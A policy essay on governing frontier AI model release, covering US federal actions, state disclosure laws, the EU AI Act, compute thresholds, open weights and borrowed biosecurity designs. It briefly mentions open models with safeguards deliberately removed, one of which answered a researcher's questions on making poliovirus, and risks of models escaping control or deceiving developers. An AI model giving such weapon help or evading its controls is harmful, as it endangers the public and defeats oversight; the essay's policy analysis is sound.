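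Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's two strongest models offline. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 26 June announcement that it had shown officials the model and, "at their request", would first release it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

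### An unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document or say what measures it would use in testing or when companies would start using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and in September received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

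Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually close to the Democrats, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that developers have good reason to treat a request as an order after what happened to Anthropic. He also worries about favouritism, because officials could secretly decide that one political party's national committee was a trusted partner and the other's was not, or hold back one company's model while a competitor released its own. In a later article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) adds that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

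His political examples are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. The company also had ordinary reasons to keep officials happy, and the delay was short. But the law on informal censorship, which protects a journal from a government request backed by a threat, also has to deal with implied threats, and the export directive against Anthropic was two weeks old. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, writing before either episode, described the order as voluntary in form but noted how much official machinery it created.

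"Licensing" may be too favourable a description of this arrangement. A licence applicant can normally read the criteria, get a decision and appeal against it, but a developer has none of these protections unless the unpublished document provides them. Conner concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

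The administration's more public effort is less demanding of companies. On 29 September, six AI firms signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves".

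LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that some advocacy groups sued five leading companies on 12 November to halt further development. If they won, a court would stop models before the companies could decide whether to release them.

### Disclosure laws in the states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version copies much of SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley describes the Act's final terms in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

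Both laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Before deploying a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and send officials regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. New York requires the summaries for officials every three months.

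The New York law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight, or a model escaping control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

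Neither law lets an official forbid a release. New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the final law relies on disclosure and fines. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). For the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

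A developer's duty to follow its own framework could still affect a release. If a developer publishes a promise not to release a model above some threshold without particular safeguards, the state can punish it for breaking that promise. This gives voluntary frameworks more force than they had, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

A third state, Illinois, has tried to make such promises easier to check. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of whether leading developers comply with their frameworks. New York had included an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

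These laws do not restrict research papers. They do require developers to publish information, which raises a separate speech question now before the Ninth Circuit in xAI's case. The New York law lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security, so a company does not have to publish the prompts that got past its filters. It also excludes risks from publicly available information, so a model does not count as a catastrophic risk just because it recites a textbook.

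Congress could replace all three laws. A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state rules that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A House draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and blocked state laws on model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into federal law and then overriding the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), but Amodei wants states to be free to go beyond a federal minimum in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). This dispute was unresolved at the end of November.

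### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce those rules from 2 August 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

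Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider that signed the accompanying code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral did, also promises to give the Commission a safety report on each such model, but does not have to wait for approval before releasing it.

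The Commission has more power after a model's release, when it can require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it does not regulate papers about models. But a laboratory that posts the weights of a powerful model for general use may become a provider and take on a provider's legal duties.

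| Rule | What triggers it | Power to stop a release | Limits on research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Tested ability, judged by the company | The company's own | None on outsiders |
| June 2026 order and federal framework | Classified tests of hacking ability | None in the order; export law supplied one in practice | None in the order; the test details are secret |
| California's SB 53, in force | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | None; fines afterwards | None; requires disclosure |
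| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | None; fines afterwards | None; requires disclosure |
| EU AI Act, in force | Presumed systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the Commission can also designate models by ability | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |

### Computing power or tested ability

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second. Together they do 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so they would take about 23 days to reach the European threshold and about 230 days to reach the American one. The company can work this out before it starts training, which is the main advantage of a computing threshold. Such a threshold also exempts nearly every university, since few could afford to train a model that large.

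The disadvantage of using computing power as a threshold is that it reflects what a model cost to make more closely than what the model can do. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training by multiplying the number of weights a model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces it trains on, and then by six. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion at a time, and it trained on about 15.5 trillion pieces of text. Its training therefore took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. The Carnegie Endowment notes that critics of an earlier Californian bill had warned that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made capable.

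A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build frontier models instead of setting a trigger for each model. The $500 million revenue test partly does this. Regulating by company makes sense for duties such as audits and internal security, which concern how a company behaves, but it would regulate a small firm with one very dangerous model more lightly.

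Ability tests measure the danger more directly, but the developer learns the result only after paying to train the model, and a low score may mean that the testers did not prompt the model well enough. Under the NSA's version, a developer also may not know which score matters. The European approach seems the most sensible of these, because it presumes that a model trained with computing power above a threshold is dangerous, lets the provider argue that its model is harmless, and lets the Commission add a model that falls below the threshold. It also depends on the Commission having enough good testers.

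### Open weights

Because a developer cannot take back published weights, all the evidence about an open model has to come before release.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The retrained version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "high" danger threshold, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of open models that others had already published. OpenAI then released the models. This was the right kind of test for a model that anyone can retrain, though it could cover only the methods OpenAI knew at the time.

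The comparison with existing open models deserves more suspicion because each release becomes the baseline for the next. A developer can fairly argue that a single release adds little danger if a similar model is already online. But if ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, they could end up with one that none of them would have released without the earlier ones.

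Companies keep releasing open models. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. Such a gap gives defenders some time, but abilities like those of Mythos will probably reach a model that anyone can download eventually.

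Amazon's pitch reflects the main commercial argument against restrictions, that customers who cannot download an American model will download a Chinese one. The Trump administration took a similar view in its July 2025 AI plan, which encouraged open models. Civil liberties groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, have focused on the harm restrictions would do to research.

The most recent evidence for restricting open models comes from security officials. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of them using cheap open models. But the agency found that the attacks were faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers were also using illicitly resold access to other models. These findings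 support better defences more clearly than they support a ban on open weights. They tell us little about biology, because a population's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed with a software update.

None of the American rules in the table requires separate permission to publish a model's weights. The state laws require the same reports whether a model is open or hosted, and participation in the federal framework is voluntary. The European Commission's power to recall a model is formally broader, but the Commission would normally use it after release, when it could do little more than make the company take down its own copy and perhaps stop European firms from offering the model.

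## Which biosecurity designs carry over to model release

A recall order does little once strangers have copied a model, so a control on open weights has to work before release or at some later point that users cannot avoid. Biosecurity has a stock of designs for this kind of problem. The argument for borrowing them has three steps:

1. Biosecurity mostly controls the dangerous artifact and leaves the scientific paper free.
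2. A model's weights are the artifact.
3. A government can therefore control weights and leave papers about AI free.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, the biological risk specialists Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues see a "ready parallel" with dual-use research. They turn that field's categories of worrying experiments into abilities that testers could look for in a model.

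Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that any field's publication habits suit AI. They wrote after the GPT-2 dispute, in which both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) suggested biosafety procedures as a model for machine learning, but it also cautioned that a field may have rules that few people follow or that do no good.

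### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The first step describes the select agent rules well, but American biosecurity also restricts experiments through funding, and the H5N1 dispute was about publishing papers. Biosecurity rules can leave most papers unrestricted because a reader still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill to use them. If the laboratory work became easy, the case for leaving papers unrestricted would weaken.

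A more basic objection is that biosecurity is a poor model to copy. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the government for drawing hard boundaries around research after 2001 instead of treating science as a social process. It argues that guards and gates help only when everyone knows what the threat is. The record partly supports this, since the lists missed mousepox and horsepox and the 2025 suspensions covered tuberculosis research. But the criticism applies mainly to rules about research and gives no reason to stop guarding smallpox.

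Weights resemble a virus stock because someone can put them to use directly, but they spread differently. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), notes that the French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed. A virus copies itself too, but growing and moving it takes equipment and exposes the handler to infection.

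Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have also fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Critics of AI export controls often cite encryption. CEPA, a think tank, relays the Center for Data Innovation's view that the American encryption rules of the 1990s hurt business and left internet users abroad less secure, with little evidence that they achieved their aims. That history is a good reason to doubt controls on files already in circulation, but it is a weaker guide to unreleased frontier weights, because a competent programmer could write encryption software from a textbook and nobody can build a frontier model that way.

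Publishing weights is also a research practice, and Pannu and colleagues observe that academic incentives favour the open release of both code and weights. Virologists share strains too, but a colleague has to request the sample and someone has to ship it, and the select agent rules apply to the shipment. An AI researcher can post the model online with the paper. Biologists can mostly still check each other's results under controls on biological materials, but a control on weights would stop AI researchers from using the weights to check results, unless vetted researchers could still examine them somewhere.

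The third step has a gap, because a paper on training methods may pass on the capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* how OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to make the model work through a problem before answering. Nearly every other frontier company soon had its own version. OpenAI kept its method largely secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in a paper in January 2025.

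Someone who reads a paper on how to train a dangerous model still needs a great many chips to train one, much as a reader of a virology paper still needs a laboratory. This protection shrinks with time. Suppose that training the model costs $100 million today and that better methods cut the cost to a third of the previous year's each year. After four years it would cost about $1.2 million, and the papers explaining those methods would account for much of the drop.

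Mark and Scher cite a case in which withholding a paper probably mattered a great deal. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld several results on nuclear fission, including measurements showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Germany had the skill and industry it needed, but its scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

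Controlling model weights while leaving papers unrestricted could offer real protection against small groups, but much less against a large company or a rival state with its own chips. Mark and Scher discuss classifying some AI research for this reason, despite the legal obstacles.

The comparison with biosecurity is still useful as a source of designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing that compares AI to nuclear technology, found that several uses of that analogy do not depend on the two technologies being alike. A regulator can borrow one biosecurity rule and reject another, if the conditions that made the borrowed rule work also exist in AI.

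### Marginal risk

A regulator also has to decide what to compare a model with. *Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other resources, such as a search engine, a textbook or an existing model. NTIA adopted it to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems that pose similar risks.

Suppose volunteers draft plans for a biological attack and experts score the plans out of 100. The volunteers score 25 with only the internet, 55 with the best open model already online, and 60 with a new model. The new model adds 35 points compared with the internet alone, but only 5 compared with a model anyone can already download. If a company keeps the new model on its own servers, with filters that hold users' scores to 30, it adds only 5 points compared with the internet alone. If the filters prove too weak, the company can tighten them the next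 day.

The comparison matters more for open weights because the developer has only one chance to make it, before release. It can do so by testing a version retrained for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Once the model is public, its score of 60 becomes the baseline. To stop such small steps from adding up, Shevlane and Dafoe propose that developers ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". A regulator could apply this by leaving releases it has approved out of the baseline, so that ten successive 5-point increases count as a 50-point increase. Foreign releases would still count toward the baseline because the regulator cannot prevent them. If a Chinese model that scores 60 is already online, refusing an American one with the same score prevents little harm.

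In practice, open models have trailed the best closed models by small margins. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that leading Chinese open models did about as well. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

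The day after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two models offline in June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to Lawfare. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. A regulator would need to test whether GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's models, because the timing alone does not show that it did.

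How much a few months help depends on the defence. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open weights argue that a broad community can find a model's vulnerabilities, build safeguards and improve them. This argument is often persuasive for hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and patch them. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei replied that biology may favour the attacker. A capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years even when it goes well. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar point earlier about viruses for which no vaccine exists, such as HIV. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Microsoft rents out the computers that run open ones. But Amodei has the better argument on biology, and a single rule for both hazards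 would probably be too strict for hacking or too lax for biology.

Marginal risk also depends on who the attacker is. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A paper on virus design helps a fairly narrow group, while a model that can explain each step and correct mistakes also helps people with less training.

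In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government track how far open models trail closed ones and be ready to act. NTIA also recognized that waiting is risky because evidence of a dangerous ability may appear only after someone has built or released a model that has it.

### Judging the designs

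| Design | Verdict for model release | Reason | Effect on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and cleared staff | Good for unpublished weights | Few companies hold them, and those companies want to keep them | Small; staff can publish findings |
| Screening at a supply point | Good for hosted models and DNA orders; partial for chips | A model host or DNA supplier sees the request, while a chip supplier sees mostly its size | Small for DNA; larger if officials dictate which answers to block |
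| Conditions on funding | Weak for companies; useful for universities | Private money pays for frontier models | Moderate; courts may reject limits on papers |
| Local review boards | Useful as a first check | Members usually work for the developer | Small if they review only weights |
| Independent review body | Good, but needs a new law | An irreversible release needs a decision by someone with no stake in it | Potentially large; needs deadlines and a judge |
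| Time-limited pause | Good if someone uses the time | Rivals catch up within months | Brief, if the end date holds |
| Outcome-based definitions | Better than in biology | Testers can examine a finished model | Small if the rule names tasks; large if it names topics |
| Tiered access | Good for hosted models; useless for published weights | A host can vet users and withdraw access | Small for papers; refused users lose a tool |
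| Voluntary journal review | Weak | Developers do not need journals | None in law |

Registration works for pathogens when a few identifiable laboratories hold them and want to keep them, and a company with secret weights is in the same position. Counting copies of the weights is as useless as counting vials, but a weights file is large enough to be slow to steal, which a pathogen sample is not. If a data centre limits outgoing traffic to ten megabytes a second, a two-terabyte file takes more than two days to leave, which gives staff time to notice the transfer. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for the security of weights. Such a regime could reasonably include background checks on the people who can reach the file. A nationality rule like the select agent programme's would do more damage at AI companies than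 it does in laboratories, as the June directive showed when it cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Screening works only if buyers must go through a supplier and the supplier can recognise a dangerous order. A company that hosts a model can recognise a dangerous request even better than a DNA supplier can, because it reads requests in plain language. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, agrees that firms providing access are often best placed to prevent abuse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues for computing power as the main point of control, because large clusters of chips are harder to copy than algorithms and data. But a firm that rents out chips usually sees how many a customer uses and much less of what they are for, so training a virus model may look like training a model of crop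 proteins.

Screening DNA orders remains worthwhile whatever happens to AI models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents on biological tasks, shows how DNA screening and controls on models depend on each other. It recommends suppressing the ability to evade screening in all models, while giving vetted users tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments or running laboratory robots.

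Funding conditions have been the main American control on dangerous experiments, but they work poorly for AI model release. Ball and Ramakrishnan count perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Threatening to withhold grants would not influence them. Procurement is a partial substitute, since an agency can require secure weights and independent tests for the models it buys. It could not safely use a contract to control what the company says or does elsewhere, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Access to chips gives a government more power over companies. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish. Making American companies pass safety tests before they can buy chips would need a new law and would burden many harmless projects. Universities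 are easier to influence, because a government that lends them computing time can attach conditions.

Local boards suit universities, as they suit biology, because they can examine a project before anyone has a model to release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing a model's abilities, intended uses and safer alternatives before the research begins and throughout its life. But the boards that approved the mousepox work looked only at containment, so an AI board would need an explicit duty to consider misuse after release. In a company, the review board's members would also be judging a product that funds their salaries.

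That conflict is the best argument for an outside body. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. Mark and Scher cite the agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors as examples. These agencies can refuse permission themselves, whereas the new biosecurity review body advises the agencies that pay for research. A body with the power to refuse could apply the test in *Responsibility follows control*, which would block a release only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

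The biosecurity design would need two changes. The review body for dangerous research normally has 90 days, which is a long time when open models may be only four months behind closed ones. The present federal framework for AI also apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which leaves out the releases that most need a decision in advance. The industry's worry about including them is partly justified, because a slow or vindictive reviewer could keep small developers out of the market. The remedy is a high threshold for review and quick access to a judge.

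A pause can also allow time for a repair, as when Microsoft's team kept quiet about a weakness in DNA screening until suppliers had an update. But a pause can last too long. The 2014 funding pause lasted 38 months, more than five times the longest British estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Rules for pausing the publication of weights should therefore specify the tested ability that triggers a pause, end it automatically, and assign somebody a repair to make in the meantime. Otherwise a foreign model will probably reach the same level before the pause has achieved anything.

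Pannu and colleagues prefer outcome-based definitions to lists of pathogens, because lists would miss novel risks from AI. They would test whether a model can, for instance, design virus variants that evade immunity. When they wrote, this was the only example on their list that scientists had fully validated. Outcome-based definitions should work better for models than for experiments, because a tester can examine a finished model, while a virologist has to predict what an experiment will produce. But confirming that a design is dangerous means building it, so the US government has asked for harmless "peaceful proxy" tests.

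Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can define dangerous properties directly, because experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. This objection is strong for a model's tendency to deceive its developers, but weaker for virus design, where biologists have argued over the definitions for two decades. To limit the effect on speech, a rule should name tasks that a model can complete instead of subjects it can discuss.

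Tiered access needs someone who can refuse users and revoke access already granted, as a model host can. A host could also let researchers who need to study the weights themselves work inside a secure system, as custodians of health records already do. No one has this control over weights that anyone can download from a public website. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses "tiered" differently for open weights, to mean that developers publish models that pass concrete safety tests and hold back those that fail.

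Journal review carries over least well to model release, because AI researchers usually post papers online before any editor sees them, and a company can announce a model on its own website. Szilard's appeal to withhold fission research worked among a small group of physicists who feared the same enemy. The nearest equivalent to an editor is a site such as Hugging Face, which could ask for evidence of testing before hosting a very capable model. That would be a private decision, like a journal's, and a developer who was refused could host the model elsewhere.

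### A university model and a company model

Suppose a university group has used a federal grant to train a specialised model of viruses, and a company has used its own money to train a general chatbot. Independent tests show that both models give much more help with making a biological weapon than anything already available. Both developers want to write papers. The university group also wants to post its weights, and the company wants to sell hosted access and perhaps publish a smaller version later.

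Current American law would not clearly stop either from publishing the weights. The table shows what would happen if Congress adopted each design in roughly its biosecurity form, with no other rule in place.

| Design | Who may hold the weights | Who may use the model | What the developers may publish | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Both groups once registered, through cleared staff | Anyone the holder admits | Papers, but not weights | A refused group or employee |
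| Supply screening | Both groups | Customers who pass the host's checks, with dangerous requests blocked | Papers and weights | A refused customer, if the host allows it |
| Funding conditions | The company freely; the university on the grant's terms | The company's customers; users the funder permits | The company, everything; the university, papers, and weights with the funder's consent | The university |
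| Local review board | The developer's own team | Users the board permits | Papers, and weights if the board agrees | The researchers, inside their institution |
| Independent review body | Both groups, under security conditions | Users the body permits | Papers, and weights only after approval | Either developer, in court |
| Time-limited pause | Both groups | Existing users | Papers now; weights when the pause ends | A developer seeking an exemption |
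| Outcome-based definition | Depends on the rule attached to it; both models qualify | Depends on the attached rule | Papers; the attached rule decides on weights | A developer who disputes the test result |
| Tiered access | The developer or an outside custodian | Vetted users, with more checks for riskier abilities | Papers, but not weights | A refused applicant, if the scheme provides for it |
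| Voluntary journal review | Both groups | Anyone | Anything, though an editor may ask for cuts | Nobody, but the authors can publish elsewhere |

Funding conditions give the oddest result, because the university group needs permission to post a model it built to study viruses, while a company with a similar model and far more customers needs none. Registration applies to both but costs the university much more in proportion. A group of six people can hardly run a secure data centre, so it might do better to hand the weights to a custodian and keep access for its own research. Someone would then have to pay the custodian for as long as the model remained dangerous.

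Amodei proposes testing the most capable models and exempting less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. It makes more sense to base the exemption on a model's measured biological ability than on the kind of institution that built it. Otherwise the university's virus model would be exempt despite its biological ability, which is what the law needs to measure even if the model might be bad at unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

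Under every row of the table, each group remains free to publish a paper on how it trained its model, unless an editor asks for cuts. Both groups could also publish their test scores, but they should share the prompts that produced the most dangerous answers only with other testers, in confidence. Pannu and colleagues want governments to build a secure system for this sharing, since companies already withhold such tests and cannot easily compare them.

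Appeal rights are weakest for outsiders. Under an independent review body, the university could go to court if officials refused to let it publish, but a scientist elsewhere who wanted to check its results would have no obvious standing. That scientist might argue that the refusal violated a right to receive information. It would be simpler for the law to let outside researchers apply for supervised access and appeal if the custodian refuses.

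### After the weights are public

Suppose the university group posted its model before anyone tested it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that a developer loses control of a model once it is posted, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

MacCarthy points to the services people use to get and run models. Most users download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the United States can regulate those companies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory apiece, though compression reduces this considerably. Few people own that much hardware. The university's model is probably much smaller and may run on a laptop, so a rule for cloud companies might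 not cover it.

Amodei opposes bans on American firms using open models, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. MacCarthy answers that governments outlaw guns and child abuse images even though criminals ignore the law, and that driving a model underground makes it harder to find. They are partly talking about different measures. A ban on business use would mostly hurt honest firms, whereas removing a dangerous model from the main websites would make it somewhat harder for everyone to get. That might deter a careless or impulsive person, but a determined group would find another copy, particularly abroad, and MacCarthy himself sees foreign jurisdictions as the real obstacle. Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous for the same reason, and would focus on choosing how to release each model based on its risks.

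Congress could extend export controls to rented computers. According to the American Action Forum, the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license foreign access to controlled items over a network, which could include advanced chips in an American data centre. Licensing these rentals would not require cloud companies to read their customers' work, but searching for a particular set of weights would. Hospitals and law firms that use those companies would have good reason to object to such searches.

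Ordering a platform to take the model down raises its own speech problem, since scientists may want to study the file. The government would have a better case against one identified model that had failed a biological test than against a whole category. MacCarthy describes how a researcher at CivAI, a non-profit, asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. That shows the safeguards were gone, but a court would also want to know whether the answer was correct and how much it added to the published literature.

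*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. For biology, the most dependable remaining control is probably control over the supply of physical materials. Screening DNA orders is imperfect, but a person who designs a virus with a publicly released model still has to obtain the DNA, and a supplier can refuse the order without knowing which model the customer used.
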